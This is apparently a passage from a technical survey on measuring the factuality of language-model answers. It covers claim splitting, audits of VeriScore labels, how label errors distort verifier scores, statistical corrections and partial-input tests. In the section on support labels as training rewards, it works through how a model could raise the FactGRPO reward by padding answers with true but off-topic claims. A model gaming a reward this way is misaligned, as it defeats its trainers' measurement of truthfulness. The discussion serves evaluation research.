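H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and a language model estimates how likely each claim is given that list. The claim's weight is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a claim that is 99% likely has a weight of 0.01 and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3.0. CORE doesn't check the support labels, and once the trivial claims are gone, a wrong label on a remaining claim changes the score more.

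Splitting can also discard the part of a sentence that made it hard to support. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for clear cases of serious misconduct. A splitter could extract the claim that Johnson was impeached, which thousands of pages support, and lose the claim about the precedent. In their human study, one reason people called a claim inconclusive was that the results covered its parts but not the connection between them.

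### Splitting the answer or reading it whole

If splitting causes these problems, a judge might do better by reading the whole answer at once. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two approaches using four judge models. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

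The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets. Each question had one candidate answer that copied the reference and one that fell short of it. In the table, a positive difference means reading the answer whole was more accurate than splitting it into claims.

| Dataset | What is wrong with the weaker candidate | Difference in accuracy, by judge |
|---|---|---:|
| TruthfulQA | It states a false answer, often a common misconception | −3.25 to −0.5 points |
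| QAMPARI | It gives half of a list of answers | +1.75 to +7.0 points |
| ASQA | It answers half of an ambiguous question's possible meanings | +7.25 to +15.5 points |

Splitting the answer into claims worked slightly better for finding contradictions but worse for finding omissions. Omitted information isn't in the list of claims, so a judge can confirm every claim without detecting the omission. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of the incomplete answers as partial when it split them into claims.

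The best results on ASQA came from splitting the reference instead and looking for each piece in the candidate answer. The three judges tested this way were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than when they evaluated the answer whole. The equivalent for a claim and a web passage is to look for each part of the claim in the passage, because the passage must support the whole claim. This is an extrapolation, since Zhang didn't test web snippets.

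The result also depends on how strict the labels are. Zhang assigned them by a rule under which an ASQA answer can be labelled "partial" even if everything it states is correct. When one person labelled 60 of the items by hand, more leniently than the rule, splitting the answer was the slightly better method for every judge.

### An audit of VeriScore's labels

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five training methods meant to make language models more factual. They applied all five to the same small Llama model and scored long answers with VeriScore. No method substantially improved on the untrained model. They then checked whether VeriScore was reliable.

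Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The sample was balanced between claims VeriScore had accepted and claims it had rejected. Each annotator saw the claim, the sentence it came from and up to ten search results. A claim counted as supported only if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and numbers. If the results conflicted or covered only part of the claim, the annotator chose "cannot tell", which the analysis counts as unsupported.

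The annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. These percentages imply about 4 false support labels among 122 accepted claims and about 28 missed ones among 81 rejected claims, so missed support was the larger problem in this audit. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

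The 97% excludes the hardest cases, the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed out of the 261 they both labelled. Borderline support is more likely to be among those. The annotators also judged the search results rather than the full pages, so a snippet that had lost its "It is a myth that" would have misled them as well as the judge. Even so, this finding points in the opposite direction from the one in *ElementCheck*, where GPT-4o-mini accepted most unsupported sentences. The tests used different checkers, and one scored whole sentences while the other scored short claims, so neither shows which way another checker will err.

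Amatya and colleagues also audited two other kinds of machine label. The table shows the share of each label that the annotators confirmed, again counting only the cases where they agreed with each other.

| Machine label | Confirmed |
|---|---:|
| Supported by web results | 97% |
| Not supported by web results | 65% |
| Supported by Wikipedia | 76% |
| Not supported by Wikipedia | 78% |
| Relevant to the question | 99% |
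| Irrelevant to the question | 55% |

For the Wikipedia labels, the same verifier checked the biography claims a second time, using passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results. About a quarter of the "supported" labels from this check were wrong, so a verifier that rarely wrongly labels claims as supported with one source may do so often with another.

Changing the source from web results to Wikipedia also lowered precision by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers. The untrained model fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. Some of the difference must be real support that Wikipedia lacks, since one article can't contain everything on the web about a person. The change of source also altered the ranking of the training methods. No training method changed precision nearly as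 much, except the one that reduced the model's answers to a few words.

The last two rows of the table concern whether a claim is relevant to the question. A passage that is irrelevant to a claim can't support it, but a claim that is irrelevant to the question may still be well supported. When a user asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Search results support both claims about garden designers, but neither is about Suarez.

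VeriScore counts claims that are irrelevant to the question in full. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions for the models that wrote long answers. These figures are upper limits because the annotators confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels, so the filter also removed many claims that did answer the question.

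VeriScore labelled some text as supported even though it made no claim, such as the bare song title "One Moment More", which it extracted from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. Two runs of splitting the same answers into claims produced identical lists less than half the time.

### Support labels as training rewards

Developers also use these labels to train models. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster checker, was trained and tested on data labeled by VeriScore, so a version that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce VeriScore's errors. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score counts supported claims, the model can raise its score by adding claims that are easy to support.

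FactGRPO, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, uses a reward of this kind. With the settings that its developers released, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$r = \frac{S}{1 + T} + 0.1 \times J$$

where T is the number of claims and S the number that VeriScore labels as supported. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. It is the only term that takes relevance into account.

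Suppose an answer about the Lindmark Bridge makes ten claims, four of which are supported. The first term is 4/11, or 0.36. If the model adds ten true statements about bridges in general, the term rises to 14/21, or 0.67. The penalty for going off topic is at most 0.1. The answer about garden designers scored 0.93 on this term, while a model that only said it had no information would score 0 because there would be no claims to check.

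It is less certain whether training on this reward teaches models to pad. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies by the model trained with FactGRPO. That was at the bottom of the range for methods whose models wrote long answers, which ran from 36% to 46%. Their run was also only about a tenth as long as the original. The reward clearly gives credit for off-topic claims, but this experiment doesn't show a model learning to take advantage of that.

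If the search finds no evidence for a true claim, VeriScore gives it the same label as a false one. A reward based on these labels therefore favours widely repeated facts over true facts that few pages mention.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, score the whole answer instead of counting supported claims. A judge compares the answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Padding an answer can't raise its reward and makes a contradiction more likely. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and another with VeriScore as the reward. In long answers, 45.8% of the first model's claims were incorrect, compared with 51.7% of the second's. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with VeriScore.

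This reward has a gap too, because an invented detail that no document mentions contradicts nothing and passes. In the human study by Song and colleagues, search results contradicted only 2.8% of claims and left 40% partly unresolved. Chen and colleagues use longer extracts from full web pages, which should reveal more contradictions than snippets do, but they collect the pages before training starts. If a model later invents something those pages don't cover, the judge can't check it.

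## When wrong support labels raise a score and when they lower it

It is natural to assume that a dataset with false support labels makes verifiers look better than they are. Written out, the argument is:

1. Some passages that do not sufficiently support their claims carry a "supported" label.
2. The verifier under test accepts the same passages.
3. The score counts how often the verifier agrees with the labels.
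4. The score is therefore higher than the verifier's true accuracy.

The labelling errors described so far leave little doubt that some support labels are wrong, and accuracy and macro-F1 both measure agreement with the labels. The main uncertainty is whether the verifier accepts the same passages that were wrongly labelled as support, because a verifier that makes different mistakes gets a score that is too low.

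### One thousand claims

Suppose a test set has 1,000 claims, each with one passage. The passages sufficiently support 600 of the claims but not the other 400. Annotators wrongly labelled 100 of those 400 "supported", so the set has 700 "supported" labels and 300 "not supported" labels.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims, of which 600 are supported and 400 are not, but 100 of the unsupported claims are wrongly labelled as supported. A perfect verifier rejects those 100 claims, so it disagrees with their labels and scores 90%. A lenient verifier that accepts them and judges every other claim correctly scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

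A second lenient verifier also accepts 100 of the 400 unsupported claims, but these are chosen at random. On average, 25 of them are mislabelled and 75 are labelled correctly. Its verdicts then match the labels on the 600 supported claims, those 25, and the 225 correctly labelled unsupported claims that it rejects. Its expected score is 85%, five points below its true accuracy.

| Verifier | Mistakes | True accuracy | Score |
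|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perfect | None | 100% | 90% |
| Lenient, same errors as the labels | Accepts the 100 mislabelled claims | 90% | 100% |
| Lenient, independent errors | Accepts a random 100 of the 400 | 90% | 85% (expected) |
| Strict | Rejects 60 of the 600 supported claims | 94% | 84% |

Wrong support labels raise a verifier's score when the verifier makes the same errors, and lower it when the errors are independent. The ranking is reversed in the first two rows, where the perfect verifier scores ten points less than one that makes 100 mistakes. Macro-F1 gives the same order, with 1.00 for the lenient verifier that shares the labels' errors, 0.89 for the perfect verifier and about 0.82 for the remaining one.

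Rankings can reverse even when no verifier copies the labels' errors. The strict verifier is more accurate than the lenient one whose errors are independent of the labels' errors (94% against 90%), but it scores one point lower. All the wrong labels here are false support labels, so the scoring sometimes counts a wrong acceptance as correct but never a wrong rejection.

### How many errors a verifier has to share

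Let n be the number of claims, w the number with wrong labels, and k the number of those on which the verifier makes the same mistake. The verifier gets undeserved credit on k claims and loses deserved credit on the other w − k. With two labels, this gives

$$\text{score} - \text{true accuracy} = \frac{k - (w - k)}{n} = \frac{2k - w}{n}$$

The score is too high only if the verifier repeats more than half of the label errors, which in the example means more than 50 of the 100. A verifier that repeated 40 would share far more errors than the 25 expected by chance, but its score would still be two points too low. With three labels, the condition is harder to meet because the verifier and the annotator can both be wrong and still choose different labels.

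A verifier that is wrong on fewer than 5% of these 1,000 claims cannot get an inflated score, because it doesn't make enough mistakes to repeat half of the 100 wrong labels. No verifier can score above 90% without repeating some of the label errors. If an audit finds that 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, a verifier with a published score of 96% on that set must have repeated some of those errors.

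The formula also applies when annotators miss support. If they had instead labeled 100 of the 600 supported claims as unsupported, a perfect verifier would again score 90%, and an overly strict verifier that rejected the same 100 would score 100%. A verifier can therefore score high by rejecting the same good evidence that the annotators rejected.

### Why labels and verifiers make the same mistakes

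Wrong support labels raise a verifier's score most directly when the same people labelled its training data and the test set. This often happens because developers split one dataset at random into training and test items. If the annotators accepted partial support as full support, the verifier learns to do the same, and its wrong answers are scored as correct.

Another cause is using related language models as the labeller and the model being tested. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong.

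| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often, after allowing for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, so choosing a labeller from a different company only partly solves this problem. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

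These agreement rates can't be put into the formula above, because two verifiers that are both wrong always agree when the only labels are "supported" and "not supported". The relevant rate is how often both are wrong about the same claim. In a second experiment, which is closer to the problem here, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other Helm models against it. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than its source, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A dataset builder who labels claims with a language model should therefore expect the labels to understate the accuracy of any verifier better than that model.

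A hurried annotator and a poorly trained verifier may also both mistake word overlap with the claim for support. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner. Augenstein and colleagues' MultiFC model favoured passages that resembled the claim, but that doesn't show how many label errors a verifier repeats.

A model may have seen the test labels during training. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in benchmarks for reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land considers this consistent with contamination or with tuning to the benchmark. In a two-label test, agreeing with 78% of the wrong labels would inflate a score and agreeing with 38% would deflate it. The peers' figure may be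 an underestimate, because an audit based on models' answers probably finds wrong labels most easily when most models reject them.

### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly. The researchers took 160 items from each of four datasets for judging whether one text is consistent with another. The datasets cover summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. The fact-verification dataset, VitaminC, pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia revisions. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 labelled every item under four prompts. Wherever the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either one, then discussed any disagreements.

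They found wrong labels on 8.1% of the VitaminC items and 6.2% to 21.2% of the items in the other datasets, or about 84 of the 640 items in total. They then scored nine models against the original and the corrected labels. The models are long out of date, but the changes in their scores are still informative. The last column below applies the formula above to the published accuracies, so it is approximate.

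| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Label errors repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 12% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 12% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 39% |
| DeBERTa-v3, first trained on similar tasks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 50% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 61% |

The wrong labels had lowered the scores of the general-purpose language models, which received only instructions. They had raised the score of DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on other items from the same datasets, with the original labels. Their ranking orders models by how well their confidence separates consistent from inconsistent texts. With the corrected labels, DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth and GPT-4 rose from third to first.

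The corrected label was "consistent" for 58% of the mislabelled items, so the original annotators had missed support more often than they had wrongly found it. DeBERTa-v3 seems to have learned to miss support too. It answered "consistent" for only 36% of the mislabelled items, almost exactly the rate at which it gave that answer elsewhere. At least part of its inflated score therefore came from items where both it and the annotators missed support.

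The design partly guarantees the rise in the language models' scores. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the items on which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together disagreed with the label. With two labels, every correction on those items means that an answer from the pair that was scored wrong is now scored right, so their combined accuracy could not have fallen. If the pair and the original annotators had both accepted a passage that gave only partial support, nobody would have rechecked it. The study shows that independent errors had lowered these models' scores, but it can't show how many shared errors had raised them.

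*Verifying the Verifiers*, a later study by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), gives a similar result for newer models. They corrected labels in a collection drawn from 14 fact-checking datasets and removed items on which careful readers could disagree. Macro-F1 rose by 8 to 13 points for all nine models they compared, although MiniCheck, a small verifier trained for the task, fell from second place to fifth. The comparison excluded the four models that had helped find the errors, which avoids the most obvious circularity. Removing the ambiguous items probably accounts for much of the rise, because most of the models had scored very badly on them. Seo and colleagues inspected only items where at least one model's verdict differed from the label, so they would again have missed errors that all their models shared.

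### Factual precision needs a different calculation

Factual precision counts the claims that a machine labeller accepts, not its agreement with gold labels, so every false acceptance raises it and every missed one lowers it. Let π be the true share of supported claims, t the rate at which the labeller accepts supported claims, and f the rate at which it accepts unsupported ones. The observed precision p is then, on average,

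$$p = \pi t + (1 - \pi) f$$

Suppose the 1,000 claims in the example come from a language model's answers, and a labeller with t = 0.95 and f = 0.20 checks them. It accepts 570 of the 600 supported claims and 80 of the 400 unsupported ones, so the observed precision is 65% and the true figure is 60%. The same labeller can also err in the other direction:

| True share supported | Observed precision | Error |
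|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 points |

The observed precision is right when false acceptances and missed ones cancel out, which happens when the true share is

$$\pi = \frac{f}{f + (1 - t)}$$

Here the threshold is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives it for language-model judges in general. The raw score is too high when the true score is below the threshold and too low when it is above. The same labeller's errors can therefore raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's, which shrinks the measured gap between them. With these error rates, a true difference of ten points appears as 7.5.

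If the labeller accepts every supported claim, the threshold is 100%, and any false acceptance makes the score too high. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) presents a method with a statistical guarantee on how factual a system's answers are, but the labels behind the guarantee miss about one unsupported claim in three. The paper acknowledges that the true rate may therefore be lower than reported.

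A labeller can also be unreliable on individual items and still give a nearly correct total, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommended products exist in a catalogue. Its judge made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only four points.

### Correcting the observed precision

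Solving the equation for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

With an observed precision of 0.70, t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the corrected precision is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. To estimate t and f, someone has to label a sample of claims by hand and compare the labels with the machine's.

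The rates t and f must be shares of the truly supported and truly unsupported claims. Some audits, such as Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, instead report the share of the labeller's *accepted* claims that were right. That share can't replace t and f because it changes with the true share of supported claims, even if the labeller behaves the same way. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because its error rates can come from a sample whose share of supported claims differs from the dataset's, provided the labeller's acceptance rate for each kind of claim is the same in both.

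### When the correction fails

The correction divides by the difference between t and f. If the two are equal, the labeller accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often, so its output contains no information about the true share and the correction is undefined. If they are close, small errors in p become large errors in the corrected figure. They were close for GPT-4o-mini in *ElementCheck*'s test with ten snippets, where t was 0.945 and f was 0.839. With those rates, a text with half its sentences supported would have an observed precision of 89%, and one with 80% supported would have 92%. The correction would multiply any error in the observed precision by more than nine.

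Small samples make the corrected estimate imprecise even when t and f are far apart. Suppose the rates of 0.95 and 0.20 came from 100 hand-labelled claims of each kind, and the observed 0.70 from 1,000 claims. The 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' formula then runs from about 0.60 to 0.74, which includes the uncorrected figure. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, and its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because one of the error rates came from only 32 people.

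The corrected precision can also be impossible: it is negative if the observed precision is lower than f, and above 100% if the observed precision is higher than t. Edwards and colleagues treat such values as a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for the data. For one catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, an error rate was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a related failure in a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them. Similarly, the formula cannot recover the true precision when a labeller marks every claim as supported.

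The error rates must also apply to the claims being scored. A labeller may be better at spotting one model's false claims than another's, as the same-company effect found by Kim and colleagues suggests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison between two models. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, on which Google's Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

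| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates made the comparison worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. Using separate rates avoided the confident wrong answer but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, which uses the judge to refine the average of the human labels, put the right model ahead but tripled the lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and, when the judge is this weak, making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

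It is sometimes better to estimate a score directly from human labels than to use those labels to correct a machine labeller's score. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for a fixed number of human labels and gave a condition the labeller must meet before the corrected score can be more precise. For a labeller that is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, the condition implies that it must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven labellers they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, met the condition.

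All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards that verdict. Suppose a machine labeller agrees with every human label in the 1,000-claim example, including the 100 unsupported claims wrongly labelled as supported. An audit against those labels finds t = 1 and f = 0, so the correction leaves the observed precision at 70%, although the passages support only 60% of the claims.

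## Tests that hide or swap the claim or the evidence

Correcting a score requires reliable human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. A partial-input test is a cheaper check that hides or swaps the claim or the evidence to see whether a system's score depends on it. If a verifier scores as well without the passage as with it, the score doesn't measure how well the verifier reads passages.

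| Test | Expected result if the evidence matters | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the claim | No better than guessing | The wording gives away the label, or the model remembers the facts |
| Show only the evidence | No better than guessing | The passages give away the label |
| Swap in another claim's evidence | "Supported" and "refuted" become "not enough information" | The verifier ignores the passage |
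| Alter one detail of the claim or passage | The verdict changes | The verifier doesn't check that detail |
| Replace retrieved evidence with gold evidence | Accuracy rises | The search was already good, or the verifier doesn't use the evidence |

### Hiding the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label FEVER claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. NSMN, a leading verifier that used the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher.

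Much of the explanation is that FEVER's annotators often made false claims by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" and 88% of occurrences of "failed to" were in refuted claims. A model can learn this pattern without any information about the subject.

Some of BERT's accuracy could also have come from facts in its training data, which included Wikipedia. To estimate how much background knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained an older claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so the cues in the claims seem to matter much more than background knowledge.

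They then built a test set in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. For each of 239 FEVER claim-passage pairs, they wrote a contrary claim and a contrary passage. In one original pair, the claim and the passage both call the actor Tim Roth English, and the new claim and passage both call him American. Combining the two claims with the two passages gives four pairs. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a model that sees only the claim gets exactly half of them right.

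NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Wrong labels can't explain much of the drop, since two people who relabelled 285 of the pairs agreed with 94% of the labels. But background knowledge may have misled the models where the new passages contradict well-known facts. One passage, for example, says that the basketball player Magic Johnson never played for the Lakers.

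On FEVER, the language model RoBERTa reached 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020). On MultiFC, RoBERTa did better without the evidence.

Usmanova and colleagues provide the most recent comparison across datasets. Their simplest claim-only model counts words, giving more weight to rare ones, and learns which words go with which label. It beat random guessing on all four datasets:

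| Dataset | Claims | Gain over guessing, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---:|
| SciFact | Written by biomedical experts | 6.5 |
| AVeriTeC | Checked by journalists | 13.7 |
| Climate-FEVER | About climate, from the web | 15.0 |
| ClimateCheck | About climate, from social media | 26.7 |

On ClimateCheck, this word-counting model reached 60.2% accuracy, while the top two systems from a 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which search for evidence, reached 37.0% and 39.7%. The comparison favors the word-counting model because it was the only one of the three trained on ClimateCheck. The result still shows that the wording of ClimateCheck's claims carries a lot of information about their labels.

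On AVeriTeC, the word counter's accuracy was 55.2%, below the roughly 60% that a model would get by calling every claim refuted. Only macro-F1, which penalises that strategy, shows that the wording contains useful cues.

Chen and Li (2026) give a more extreme example in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*. When they removed the evidence, the small language model Qwen3-8B answered "not enough information" every time, which is the right response to a missing passage. The same answer scored 1.6% on FEVEROUS (a successor to FEVER that includes tables), 39.1% on FEVER and 83.9% on SciFact, where they paired claims with retrieved abstracts that mostly neither supported nor refuted them. Someone who saw only the SciFact score might wrongly conclude that SciFact's labels can be predicted from the claims alone.

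A large language model's high claim-only score is also harder to interpret. In a test by Usmanova and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly labelled 81.0% of 63 sampled AVeriTeC claims without evidence. The claims came from published fact-checks, so the model may have recalled the facts, or even the verdicts, instead of picking up cues from the wording.

### Hiding the claim

A model that sees only the evidence doesn't know what it is supposed to verify, so it should do no better than guessing. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, tested this on 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 Snopes claims from MultiFC. The evidence for each was the top ten Google snippets, without any from the site that had checked the claim. They trained three kinds of model on the claim, the evidence or both. BERT's macro-F1 scores were:

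| Input | PolitiFact (six labels) | Snopes (five labels) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.292 | 0.313 |

On PolitiFact, adding the claim to the snippets lowered BERT's score by 0.067. But it slightly raised the PolitiFact score of a simpler model, a random forest, from 0.299 to 0.304, and it raised BERT's accuracy on Snopes from 53.1% to 55.6%. All of these scores are low, so the snippets alone are far from enough to predict every verdict.

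Hansen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two claims, "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat". A search could return the same pages for both. A model that ignores the claim must then give both the same verdict, so it can't get both right, however good the pages are.

The snippets could reveal the verdict in several ways, including through the leaked fact-checks that Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC and possibly through writing style. In a follow-up also called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) kept only the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the same data to remove some of the emotional tone. On Snopes, adding the claim to the evidence lowered BERT's macro-F1 by 0.003 before this change and raised it by 0.046 afterwards. On PolitiFact, evidence alone still worked better than evidence with the claim after every change they tried. This suggests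 that style matters on Snopes, but the differences are small.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that models given both the claim and the evidence aren't learning to reason, but another of their experiments complicates this. When they removed snippets one at a time, the BERT model trained on both texts lost very little accuracy. It was barely using the evidence, even though the evidence contained the stronger signal.

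### Swapping the evidence

A claim-only model is trained separately from the verifier that people use, so its success shows that the dataset contains a shortcut but does not show whether the verifier uses it. Deleting the passage from the verifier's input is also a poor test of this, because the verifier may behave oddly on a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replace one part of the input with the same part of another example chosen at random. For fact-checking, this means giving the verifier another claim's passage, which should change "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information". They count how often the answer changes, leaving out items where the original answer was neutral.

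Models were also tested on other tasks that compare two inputs, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, a small dataset for that task, models changed at least 97% of their answers. On MNLI, a larger dataset with strong cues in the second sentence, trained models changed between 47% and 82%. Models trained on some reading-comprehension datasets changed more than 95% of their answers, even though those datasets also had strong cues. A shortcut in the data is therefore a reason to test the verifier, but it doesn't prove that the verifier has a problem.

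A model can become more accurate while relying less on one of its inputs. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed 93% of its MNLI answers after one input was swapped. With three sets of examples, it was more accurate but changed only 62% of its answers.

Swap tests can mislead if they include neutral answers. After a swap, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer as before on 78.5% of Chen and Li's SciFact items, compared with 53.9% on FEVER. The higher SciFact rate doesn't show that the model ignored the abstracts, because "not enough information" was usually the right answer both before and after the swap.

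Another weakness of random swaps is that the new passage may turn out to be relevant. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swaps per dataset by hand and dropped SNLI, which is based on image captions, because the expected label was right for only 70% of its swaps. A dataset with many claims about the same politician could have the same problem.

Second, a verifier can pass by checking whether the claim and the passage share words, because random pairs rarely do. This matters especially for web snippets. A verifier that treats topical relevance as support would correctly reject a passage on vaccines for the claim about the Lindmark Bridge, but wrongly accept one saying that the bridge is north of the harbour. The swapped passage should therefore be about the same subject as the claim, and someone should check that it neither supports nor refutes the claim.

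### Changing one detail

The hardest swap replaces the evidence with an almost identical passage that has a different implication. In *Get Your Vitamin C!* (2021), Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built the VitaminC dataset from edits to Wikipedia. Annotators looked at 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, other annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and, where possible, another that the new sentence supported.

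One edit changed the figure for worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, and the new one refutes it. Annotators avoided copying exact figures where they could, so that matching words wouldn't reveal the answer. The dataset has 488,904 claim-evidence pairs, a third of them from edits that annotators invented.

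The table compares a small language model trained only on FEVER with the same model trained on FEVER and VitaminC.

| Training data | Accuracy on FEVER | Verdicts that changed with the evidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 56% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 86% |

The first model had the higher FEVER score, although its verdict stayed the same in 44% of cases where the evidence had changed enough to require a different one. Choosing between the models by ordinary accuracy would have meant choosing the one that relied less on the evidence.

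This test reverses the false-variant test by changing the passage instead of the claim. Researchers still use VitaminC this way. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) selects 5,227 test-set pairs in which the same claim has opposite labels solely because a number in the evidence changed.

VitaminC's labels also contain errors. Nahum and colleagues found that 8.1% of their VitaminC sample had the wrong label. If errors were independent, about 16% of pairs would contain at least one (1 − 0.919² = 0.155), and a perfect verifier would seem to fail on those pairs.

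### Supplying gold evidence

Replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own improves the evidence, while the other tests worsen or remove it. The replacement test helps to separate bad searches from bad judgement. Usmanova and colleagues ran it on two Llama models and also compared retrieved evidence with none. The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Llama 8B, none to retrieved | Llama 70B, none to retrieved | Llama 8B, retrieved to gold | Llama 70B, retrieved to gold |
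|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AVeriTeC | +21.6 | +6.8 | +16 | +14 |
| SciFact | +0.3 | +0.3 | +19 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | −24.4 | −19.4 | +14 | +15 |
| Climate-FEVER | +3.9 | +20.1 | +20 | +22 |

Some of the large gains from retrieved evidence reflect very low scores without it. Llama 8B was right on 31.0% of AVeriTeC claims without evidence and 52.6% with it, a gain of 21.6 points, but always answering "refuted" would have scored higher. Llama 70B scored 24.0% on Climate-FEVER without evidence because it called more than 85% of the claims refuted.

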